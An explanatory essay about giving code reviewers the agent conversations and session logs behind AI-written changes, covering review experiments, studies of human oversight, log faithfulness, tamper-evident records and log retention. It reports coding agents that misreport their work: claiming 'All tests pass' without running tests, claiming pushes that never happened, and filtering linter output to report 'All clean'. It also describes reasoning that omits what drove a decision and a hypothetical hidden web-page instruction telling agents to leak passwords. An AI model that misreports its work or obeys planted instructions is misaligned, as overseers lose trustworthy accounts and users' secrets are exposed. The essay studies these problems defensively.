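The diff-only reviewers didn't get the task description, so they could see what the code did but not what it was supposed to do. Reviewers in the other conditions could read the description as the first entry in the log, and the model that wrote the reference comments had it too. If the agent forgot one of six listed requirements, a reviewer with the description could notice the gap, while a diff-only reviewer would have to guess that the requirement existed.

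Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from the request alone. The experiment had no condition with only the diff and the request, so it can't show how much the rest of the conversation added. In the closest check, Luo and colleagues found that 98.7% of the 4,928 questions in the maps cite something in the log beyond the request. So the maps drew on the log, but a reviewer may not have needed it to think of the same questions. A careful reader of the FastAPI request, for example, might also have tried nested routers.

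Reviewers with the full log also had the request, but they gained only 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 for reviewers with the conversation. This could mean that the request doesn't explain the whole 6.0-point gain. But a long log could also have distracted reviewers from the request, and the experiment can't rule that out.

Most teams already give reviewers an issue or a description with the diff. Adding the conversation to that probably helps by less than six points. Measuring this by reviewing all 339 implementations in both tools with only the diff and the request would cost a few hundred dollars, judging by the costs of the other reviews.

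The experiment may also understate the value of real conversations. Each task began with a complete written request, and the agent worked alone, so the logs contain no corrections from a person. In Ruth's session, the most important information was in her corrections. A benchmark in which people added requirements during the task would show whether AI reviewers use them.

### False alarms

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer could reach 100% by flagging everything. Luo and colleagues didn't report precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct. They reasoned that a comment missing from the reference list may still be valid, so counting it as a false alarm would be misleading.

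The gain didn't come from making more comments. Across the six combinations, reviewers who saw only the diff made 1,945 comments and matched 428 reference comments. Reviewers with the conversation made slightly fewer comments, 1,890, but matched 545. Those with the map made 1,994 and matched 574. These figures don't show how many of the unmatched comments would have wasted an author's time.

In an October experiment, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly (*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*). They had six AI reviewers label patches written by other agents as "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", and used the benchmark's official tests to decide which patches were correct. Every reviewer received the issue the patch was meant to solve, which removes the main uncertainty in Luo and colleagues' comparison. The reviewers were older or smaller models, of which GPT-4.1 is the best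 known.

The reviewers rarely rejected anything when they saw only the patch and the issue. In a first set of 32 patches, nine had missing behaviour, and the smallest model accepted all nine. But the full log didn't give any of the six reviewers the best balance between catching bad patches and accepting good ones.

Guo and colleagues then organised the evidence for the reviewers, with a list of the requirements and of what might be missing. Nobody had checked whether the items were true. In the first set, GPT-4.1 now caught 10 of the 11 bad patches, but it also rejected 18 of the 21 good ones. Such a reviewer is almost useless, because it rejects good patches nearly as often as bad ones. On a further 122 patches, it caught 69% of the bad ones and rejected 62% of the good ones.

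Luo and colleagues' map is also an organised list of suspicions, so it could have the same problem. But their reviewers could run code to test each suspicion, as in the cattrs example. Guo and colleagues' results support testing suspicions this way. GPT-4.1 classified all 122 patches correctly when the reviewers received the official test results. That is a best case, because the same tests had determined which patches were correct, and teams have no such tests for new code. When the process used new tests written by an AI system, backed up by the smallest reviewer, it caught 76% of the bad patches but rejected 66% of the good ones.

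The AI-written tests were much more useful when they failed. If a test failed both before and after the patch, the patch was bad 82% of the time. If the patch made the test pass, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. One agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false for an option. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)` and added its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the code still accepted 1. The agent's test and explanation made the patch look more convincing, but only a test that used 1 would have exposed the mistake.

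### What the extra reading costs

Conversation reviews were cheap, with a median cost of $0.45 to $0.60 across the six combinations, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Their median time was under three minutes in every combination. Map reviews took 3.2 to 7.1 minutes and cost $1.13 to $2.06.

| Method | Typical cost per review | Yearly cost for 7,500 reviews | Extra cost per additional reference comment |
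|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | $0.45 | $3,400 | – |
| Conversation | $0.52 | $3,900 | about $0.40 |
| Map | $1.58 | $11,800 | about $5 |

The typical costs are averages of the six medians, so the last two columns are only rough estimates. The yearly figure assumes the illustrative team's 30 pull requests a day. Real conversations, with a dozen or more prompts, may be longer than those in the experiment and cost more to read. Even so, the map's cost is small compared with an engineer's salary, and either method would pay for itself if it prevented a few serious faults a year.

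A team that adds the conversation should probably also keep a reviewer that sees only the code. The map reviewers missed 140 of the 428 reference comments that the diff-only reviewers matched. AI reviewers vary from run to run, so a second diff-only review would also have missed some of the 428. But a reviewer who starts from the author's account may pay less attention to what the author never mentioned. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the reviewer inspect the code first and then use the log to challenge its conclusions. This method reached 27.1%, which was higher than with the diff alone but lower than with the conversation.

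### People seldom read the whole log

An AI reviewer can read a long conversation in seconds, but people have to decide whether reading it is worth their time. Most research on this concerns developers who supervise their own agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely followed the agent's actions or reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed.

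Many of the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done when they reviewed the result. That would have been a mistake with Ruth's cancellation feature, because she later changed the approved plan. The developers had reason to skim, though, because they tended to give agents small tasks, which they could check by running tests. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

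In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. Most read the plan attentively, but their attention fell once the agent began to write and run code. Two looked around the room until the agent produced something. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise the first one. Four people are too few to measure how common this is, but their behaviour fits the interviews.

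Developers can also miss a fault even with the whole conversation in front of them. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed small Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 cases, the code passed all the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements, and participants fixed 28 of these faults. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

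Participants who fixed the fault had spent almost twice as long on the task as the others, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. The study didn't vary access to the conversation, so it can't show whether the conversation helped. It does show that a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of a new review tool. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that users of VibeTrace considered its display of an agent's steps the most helpful part, but the study didn't test whether they found more faults in a review.

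### More confidence, little more accuracy

The closest experiment with people used an agent that looks up information on websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it used an estimate. Only three of those participants noticed, although the interface listed every step.

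The second study compared three summaries of finished sessions. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text explained the answer with links to the evidence, and a specification listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. The three groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because they often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process seemed reasonable. Piet could make the same mistake with a session log, since an agent can follow sensible steps and still use the wrong time zone.

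In the final study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and compared this interface with the standard one. Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48 in each condition. They also found errors about 40 seconds faster, which is an advantage if it holds up in larger studies. Their average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and when they wrongly accepted an answer it rose from 3.6 to 4.8. With the new interface, they were therefore more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than they were on average, perhaps because it showed green check marks beside requirements that the agent had only claimed to meet.

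The specification resembles the map in Luo and colleagues' experiment, because both turn a long log into a short list of points to check. The AI reviewers tested such points by running code, while people often looked at the list and the evidence and found them plausible. If that explains the different results, the list should contain open questions rather than ticked boxes. Participants still liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

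### Has anyone given human reviewers the prompts?

No published controlled trial seems to have given human code reviewers the prompts and measured whether they found more faults. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares eight related studies, none of which did this. Three of the studies varied what people knew about who had written the code. In the largest, with 385 developers, labelling a change as human or AI work had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it. In another, 28 students who knew that code came from an AI system checked some aspects of it more thoroughly. These three studies tested only labels, so they don't show whether reading the conversation helps reviewers find more faults.

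Rahman and colleagues' own survey suggests one reason prompts might help. When judging AI-written pull requests, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the agent. Piet could learn something about that expertise from the prompts. Ruth's correction about the stored times shows that she knows how the door locks work. If he instead found a series of messages saying only "still broken", he would have reason to check the code more carefully.

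Developers disagree about whether they want to see the conversation. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers before building EvoGraph, a code editor extension. One said the history would help decide which parts of the code to examine more closely. Another thought it could be hard for a reviewer to follow, and didn't care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good.

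EvoGraph records prompts and code changes as a branching diagram and links each change to the prompt that produced it. A developer can return to any point, try a different prompt, and compare or merge the results. In Ruth's October session, the attempt to store local times would remain visible as a separate branch, and she could see where she had changed direction. Twenty people tried both EvoGraph and an ordinary AI programming interface. They found that EvoGraph made it easier to explore alternatives and track changes, with less mental effort. But they were programming rather than reviewing someone else's work, so the study doesn't settle the disagreement between the two developers.

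A useful trial would plant faults in some changes and leave others correct. It would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. All three would see the diff and a good description, but one would also see the conversation and another would also see a short list of assumptions to test. The trial would count the faults they found, the correct changes they rejected and the time they took. If human reviewers find about half of the faults and the conversation adds six percentage points, each group would need roughly 1,100 reviews of faulty changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studies with a dozen participants can't settle the question unless the effect is very large.

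In the meantime, a team can give the conversation to its AI reviewers with little effort. Ruth could give Piet a list of the two or three assumptions most likely to be wrong, with a test for each. For the cancellation feature, she might ask him to cancel a booking, then check whether the hall door still opens at the booked time.

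## Is the conversation a true record of what the agent did and why?

When the agent finished Ruth's October fix, it reported that it had found the cause, changed one function, added a test and run all the tests successfully. If she pastes that message into the pull request, Piet can check some of it against the diff, but he has to trust the agent for the rest.

He could compare this self-report with the plan that agents often state before they start and with the log of commands and file edits. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the software that runs the agent writes the log. The conversation also contains Ruth's prompts, which are first-hand evidence of what she asked for.

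### Four claims about 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records in 5,851 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat. A language model split each self-report into separate claims. Fixed rules, or an AI judge where the rules found no match, then linked each claim to at most one logged action. Omission is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't mention:

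```
               actions mentioned in the report
omission = 1 - -------------------------------
                     all logged actions
```

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims, as many as Ruth's agent made. If each claim matches a different action, omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The study's average was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average, and closer to one in twenty in the median session.

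High omission mostly reflects how short reports are and is not a sign of dishonesty. Ruth doesn't want a list of every file the agent opened. A report with four claims can match at most four actions, and the method counts "I updated the tests" as one action even if the agent edited twelve test files. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

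It matters more which actions are missing. The message to Ruth leaves out the attempt to store local times and the use of the server's time zone, the two mistakes that would show Piet where to look. The AI-written summaries of the nuclear software sessions had similar gaps.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. They scored each list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when items are missing or invented. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the action record. But even a completely accurate short report would do badly on this test. A list of four correct actions out of 59, for example, would score only 0.13 (2 × 4 / (4 + 59)).

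### Reports that lean towards the plan

Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the code, but it did affect the report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the records by reducing each one to a sequence of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They calculated the fraction of the report's sequence that appears in the plan in the same order, then subtracted the fraction that appears in the log. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan than to the logged work. Suppose an agent plans to read the booking code, change it and run the tests, but stops after changing it. If it reports that it changed the code and ran the tests, both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

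Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But they tended to lean towards it more as the work departed further from it (a correlation of 0.55). The report was typically closer to the log when agents followed their plan exactly, and closer to the plan when they departed from it the most.

Part of this link may come from the method. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report badly, whatever the agent based its report on. Adjusting for the length of the three records left 95% of the effect, but length doesn't measure how many kinds of action a log contains. The six categories are also coarse. Ruth's agent first rewrote the database and later converted the times inside the function. Both count as writing, so this measure couldn't show which of them a report described. Still, Piet has good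 reason to check a report more carefully when he knows that the plan changed.

### "All tests pass"

One agent in the study reported "All tests pass" but had never run the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, and its only commands were text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push, only commands that display the state of the local copy.

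The study can't show how common such claims are, because one of its validation steps failed. The AI judge had to decide whether the log supported each claim that the fixed rules couldn't match. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, without seeing them first:

| | AI judge: supported | AI judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

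The judge and the hand check agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The judge accepted far too many claims, 66 compared with 36 in the hand check.

The judge's overall result, that 35.3% of claims had no support in the log, is therefore not an error rate for agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider it a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The hand check doesn't give an error rate either, because it covered only claims that the rules had failed to match. An unsupported claim may also be true. For example, an agent that reports 39 modified files may have modified most of them in an earlier session. The omission figure is less affected, since a lenient judge matches too many actions and makes reports look more complete than they are.

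### How often is the report wrong?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a firmer figure from human annotation of the same source in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They took reports from randomly chosen sessions. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. These claims include statements that were merely more confident than the evidence allowed. The 37.2% is a share of reports, not claims, so its closeness to the 35.3% is a coincidence. Yang and colleagues don't present it as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

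They also analysed 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. Most of these claims (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved, often after real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request was unchanged. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the previous version. A reviewer who checked the log would have found the passing tests and the successful health check, and might have accepted both reports.

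Outright false reports of success seem to be less common on small, clear tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of agent and model small projects that each offered a tempting shortcut. Most combinations had no run, out of 12, in which the agent took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, all nine of the builders' unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but it makes sense to check an agent's claim that it has finished and to believe an admission that it hasn't.

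Misreporting has persisted as agents have improved. Tang and colleagues found that episodes in which developers objected became rarer, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

A team can have an AI system compare each report with the log before a person reads it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a procedure based on the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without the procedure, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

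### What the log can miss

The agent doesn't write the log, but it chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, and filtered out every line of output that didn't contain "Checked". A remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. The log accurately showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found problems.

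The same applies to tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another benchmark, agents ran tests in 99.7% of their first attempts, so a session without a test run was probably unusual. More often, the tests pass and the code is still wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software in stages and tested their own work. When an agent's last test run in a stage passed, the code passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time.

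### Does the written reasoning explain the code?

Ruth's agent repaired the function that computes bookings after a search showed that reminder emails use it too. The log contains the search and then the edit, but their order doesn't prove that the agent made the edit because of the search. In 48.2% of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the cause of the problem wasn't clear from the log.

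Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but companies that sell access to their models typically hide the full text, so the log often holds only a summary. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and the median length of that reasoning was 40 characters. Recent models also increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning.

Even the complete text of a model's reasoning may not match what produced its answer. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the prompt and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, if Ruth remarks that a colleague suspects the email code, the agent might start there because of the remark but give a purely technical reason. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models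 revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by changing one detail of a case at a time and comparing the effect on the model's decision with the reasons it gave. When a cost was removed, the models mentioned it in at least 97% of their explanations. When the framing of a report changed, they mentioned that in only 20% to 68%, although the change reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always mentioned an increase in the probability of harm, but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. A model's explanation may therefore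 include reasons that had little effect and omit the one that decided the outcome.

These were not programming tasks, and written reasoning may be more reliable in a long debugging session. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem, but also evidence that models can keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. A team can't easily look up how faithful its own agent's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results.

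Visible reasoning can still help someone find faults. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs by four models with downloadable weights, whose full reasoning they could read. The models averaged 191 checkable claims per run about the existing code and the task, and at least 9.6% of the claims were wrong. One agent had to reserve certain tags in a web forum for privileged users. It wrote: "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before saving it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". A reviewer who read "Probably exact" would have had a specific assumption to test.

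Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to at least one wrong claim. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent repaired the related fault 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the claims point to real faults, but weaker evidence that they caused them, because pointing out a mistake would help the agent in either case. For the other 61 patches, the researchers found no wrong claim directly linked to a fault. Some of those faults were in edits that the agent's reasoning didn't discuss, or that contradicted its reasoning. Wrong claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, so a reviewer who treated each one as a bug would waste a lot of time.

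Ruth could resume the session and ask the agent why it chose that function. Its answer would be another self-report, written after the fact, and useful mainly if it mentioned something she could check, such as the search that found the reminder emails.

### Making a log hard to dispute

If a club sued over missing cancellation records, its lawyer could object that the log is a plain-text file on Ruth's laptop and that she could have added the sentence about keeping those records after the fact. The log would be more credible if software outside the agent's control had recorded the whole session, an independent clock had dated it, and any later change were easy to detect.

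*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system designed to provide such evidence. The system intercepts the agent's calls to models and tools, saves them in a package, and signs the package with a private key. Changing the package afterwards makes the signature check fail. A separate timestamping service confirms that the package existed at a certain time. NovaFabric also enters each signed package in a register that only allows additions. Anyone who kept an earlier checkpoint of the register can prove that a package has since disappeared or been replaced.

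The check would detect Ruth's sentence only if she added it after the company had signed the package. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The guarantee also depends on the software recording accurately what happened, and it doesn't cover sessions that never reached the register.

In tests, NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. It recorded every expected call to a model, and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But over ten scenarios it captured only 65% of the evidence it was supposed to collect, mainly because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. It also drops events when its storage fills up, to avoid slowing the agent down. A tamper-evident record can therefore be incomplete. NovaFabric doesn't record the model's internal reasoning,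 and a signature on "All tests pass" proves only that the agent wrote it. The software is experimental, and no independent party has yet tried its verification procedure.

A team that doesn't expect to go to court can get some of this protection by committing the log to Git. Any later change to the log would alter the commit hashes, which colleagues with older copies could notice. The commit's date would still come from Ruth's own computer.

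### Linking the plan to the code

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) has the agent record, as it works, which part of a plan each piece of code belongs to, something tamper evidence doesn't help Piet work out. Before writing any code, the system divides the task into steps and gives each one an ID, a goal and requirements. Every piece of code then belongs to exactly one step, and the system files check results and later repairs under that step's ID.

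In the example, a seven-day pass has to cover day 1 and day 7. A check shows that the code for one step removes day 1 too early. The system rewrites the code for that step, leaves the rest unchanged and reruns the tests. A reviewer can then see which planned step failed, what changed and whether the test results improved.

Huang and colleagues examined the records for 200 small Python tasks. On average, 97.25% of the final records for individual steps had something in each required field: the code, its requirements, the source of its inputs and its checks. This figure measures only completeness, so a field with the wrong content still counts. A second experiment gives better evidence that the recorded links are correct. The researchers planted 100 faults, and the system selected a part of the program to repair in 93 cases. The selected part contained the fault in 88 of those 93 cases.

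AuditCoder attempted 44 repairs on the original 200 tasks. It kept the 30 that improved the results of its own tests and restored the old code in the other 14 cases. All 30 repairs it kept also passed hidden tests. A language model judged the individual steps without running tests, so a record can contain a confident verdict that is wrong. Huang and colleagues haven't tested AuditCoder on large projects with many connected files, or measured whether its records help human reviewers.

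For Ruth's October fix, such a record could link the step "move the booking on by seven days" to the line of code that does it. The door locks would appear in the record only if they were in the plan.

### Which record supports which claim?

| Claim about Ruth's October fix | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth told the agent to keep stored times in UTC | Her prompt | Whether the code does so |
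| The agent intended to store local times | The stated plan, if there is one | Whether it started to |
| All the tests passed | The test command and its full output in the log | Whether the tests cover the requirement |
| The agent told Ruth that it had finished | The self-report | Whether it had |
| A line of code carries out a certain planned step | A link recorded during the work | Whether the step was right |
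| Nobody has changed the log since Tuesday | A signature and an independent timestamp | Whether the log was true and complete on Tuesday |
| The agent chose the function because reminder emails use it | None; the search and any visible reasoning are only clues | What produced the choice |

Piet can treat anything the agent wrote as a claim to test, as the AI reviewer did with the message about hooks in cattrs. He seldom needs to know what happened inside the model. If the agent says it made the repair in a function because reminder emails use it too, he can search the code to check. If they do, that is a good reason to make the repair there, whether or not it was the agent's actual reason.

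## What should be archived, for how long, and who should read it?

Claude Code deletes Ruth's session logs after 30 days unless somebody changes a setting, while GitHub keeps the logs of Copilot's cloud sessions and doesn't let users delete them. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) note in *TraceLab* that Codex also saves every session by default, so its users should check whether and when their version deletes them. Many teams probably keep whatever their tool keeps. To choose for itself, a team has to consider which questions it may want to answer later and what harm the record could do in the meantime.

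### What an investigator could find out a year later

Suppose Piet asks an agent to speed up the calendar, and the change includes a job that deletes old bookings every night. Almost a year later, the city asks for the youth teams' cancellations, and they are gone. `git blame` leads to Piet's commit within minutes. The company now wants to know whether he asked for the deletion, whether the agent had seen the comment about the city's checks, and whether anyone tested the job. The answers depend on what the company kept:

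| Record | What an investigator could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure tag | An AI tool had some part in the commit | What Piet asked it to do |
| Written summary of decisions | He wanted old bookings removed because the calendar was slow | Any choice he didn't notice or write down |
| Prompts only | He asked for a faster calendar and later typed "yes, all of them" | What he was agreeing to |
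| Conversation | The agent had asked whether to delete cancelled bookings too | Whether it had read the comment about the city |
| Full session log | It had opened the file with the comment, and its tests didn't cover cancelled bookings | Why it went ahead |

A summary preserves the reasons for decisions well, but it is poor at explaining mistakes because its author usually hasn't noticed them yet. The summary would have been enough only if Piet had known which decision mattered, in which case he wouldn't have deleted the bookings. Keeping only the prompts doesn't work well either, because a reply such as "yes, all of them" can't be understood without the agent's question.

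Even the full log lacks readable reasoning from the model, because Claude Code and Codex encrypt it, according to Zhu and colleagues.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a prototype that records the kinds of action an agent took, their order and whether they succeeded, but no prompts, commands or output. Like NovaFabric, it is designed to reveal later changes to the record. For 45 real sessions, the records took up 20% as much space as the raw logs. For Piet's job, such a record could help show whether the agent had checked its work after the last edit, but it would not show that Piet had typed "yes".

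### The case for deleting the logs

Many developers would keep none of this beyond a good commit message. A session log can run to tens of thousands of words, most of them about files the agent opened, commands that failed and small corrections such as the color of a button. Before coding agents, nobody archived the web pages a programmer had read while working on a fix. Some people wanted version control to record every keystroke, but they never explained convincingly how anyone would use the recording. Code is useful partly because it leaves this history out, so a colleague can work with a function that does one precise thing without knowing about the failed attempts that preceded it.

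On this view, the commit message already provides the short explanation that anyone looking for background needs. An author who can't explain a change in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to merge it. If the message is inadequate, a later agent can work out the likely reason for the change from the code and its tests, and `git bisect` will find a fault faster than searching an old conversation would. Old logs can also mislead later agents because they may contain abandoned requirements.

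Most of this is right about everyday work. Nobody should have to read a log to find out what a function does. But a later agent can recover only the reasons that left evidence. If it examined Piet's job, it would correctly conclude that somebody wanted fewer bookings in the calendar, but it couldn't discover that Piet had misunderstood a question.

Log length is also less of an obstacle than it was for recorded keystrokes, because an agent can search a thousand logs for "cancelled" in minutes. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* adds that summaries go out of date when nobody maintains them. Logs go out of date too, so an agent that searches them should take its requirements from the current code and documents.

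A record can be worth keeping even if almost nobody rereads it. Companies keep receipts for years in case the tax office asks about one of them. Whether session logs are worth keeping depends on how often a team has an important question that it can answer only from the log. There is no good measurement of how often that happens.

In Khan and K S's data, when one session used a file that another had produced, the median gap between the two sessions was 8.8 days. If people also return to logs on that timescale, Claude Code's 30-day retention period would cover most of the need. But the data span only about six months, so they can't include a gap of a year, and reusing an old file is not the same as looking up an old conversation.

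The critics therefore have a strong case against putting every log beside the code for people to read, but a weaker one against a separate store that people open only when they have a reason and that deletes its contents on a fixed date. The main objection to such a store is the harm its contents could do.

### Passwords and keys

In Khan and K S's collection, 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. These appeared in 1,326 records, but the 208 most certain matches came from only five distinct keys. The same key can appear many times in a session, so removing the first occurrence isn't enough. The study was small and its sessions may not be typical, but a company that archives thousands of logs should expect to find keys in them.

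An access key can end up in an archived conversation even if the developer never types it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a computer to debug an experiment. The command that had started one of them contained an access key as a fallback value, so the key appeared in the list. Neither the prompt nor the final diff would have revealed this.

Published conversations have leaked working keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) describes how Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Somebody had pasted a key for a blockchain service into a ChatGPT conversation, which was then included in a public collection of chats. Other people reused the collection until 1,131 datasets contained the key. A Brazilian lending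 company's key had spread in a similar way, to about 18 copies.

Most of the 221,303 working credentials that Truffle Security found had come from sources other than chats, such as public code, so the total does not measure leaks from chats. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the public logs of coding agents. AgentLogs, with 75 million log entries, would be an obvious place to start.

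The files that agents keep alongside their logs can leak too. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, where JavaScript programmers share code. It found 428 packages that included a Claude Code settings file, and 33 of these files contained credentials. The file lists commands the user has approved, and some of these commands contained keys. The developers had published the files by accident, which suggests that a team can't rely on people noticing what their tools have saved.

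### Customers, colleagues and courts

Suppose the handball club's treasurer emails Ruth about a wrong booking, and she pastes the whole message into her prompt. The fix contains nothing about him, but the log has his name, his phone number and his remark that he is at home recovering from an operation. A secret scanner would miss these details because it looks for keys. Under EU data protection law, the company may have to delete them when it no longer needs them or when he asks.

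Developers already complain that AI code editors keep or expose more data than they expected. In *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of problems that developers reported with these editors, such complaints made up 15.5% of the privacy problems. This is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

Logs are also detailed records of employees at work. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the sessions in SWE-chat by the developer's behaviour, into categories such as "expert nitpicker", "vague requester" and "mind changer". A manager with access to an archive could do the same with named employees and might draw unfair conclusions, because a vague request is often good enough for a small job and people change their minds when they learn something.

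Simple numbers can also mislead. Half of the sessions in TraceLab cost $0.61 or less, but the average was $9.70 because a few were very long. A developer who spent a day on a difficult problem could look wasteful next to a colleague who made only small changes.

If developers expect their manager to read the log, some will stop asking the agent things they feel they should already know. Developers often use agents to understand existing code, so asking fewer questions could make them worse at their jobs. Others may move their questions to a private account, which would leave the company with an incomplete log and less control over its code. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Asking developers first is sensible in any country.

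Lawsuits expose casual remarks to people who weren't meant to read them. If Ruth types "just hide the error, nobody looks at that page", she may mean an internal test page, but an opposing lawyer could present the sentence as evidence of the company's attitude to its customers. Her next prompt might equally show that she told the agent to fix the error properly. A company can avoid much of this exposure by deleting logs on a regular schedule, as long as it stops deleting them once it expects a lawsuit.

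An archive can also pass an attack from one agent to another. Suppose Ruth's agent opens a web page about time zones with a hidden instruction for AI systems to send the project's passwords to an attacker. Her agent ignores it, but the page is now in the log. A year later, another agent searches the archive for "time zone", reads the same instruction and may obey it. An agent that searches old logs should therefore have no access to passwords, no way to send data out and no permission to change code.

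### How well does redaction work?

Tools can remove sensitive text before saving a log, but the results depend on what they look for. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Tools that replaced recognised credentials with labels still left 23.5% of them (about 200) exposed, because some keys appeared in pieces or inside longer strings. Every session leaked, so the rate may largely reflect how many difficult cases the researchers put into each one. Xia and Park's own system, which also tracks fragments and variants of a secret, leaked none, although only on the test they designed.

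That system works on the live conversation before the text reaches the AI company, so it has to leave enough for the agent to continue. When a cruder method replaced sensitive values with generic labels, the models completed only 2.5% of the tasks. An archived conversation is no longer needed for the agent's work, so a team can remove far more from the saved copy, including whole email addresses, file paths and screenshots. It will lose some evidence, such as which customer's data the agent had opened.

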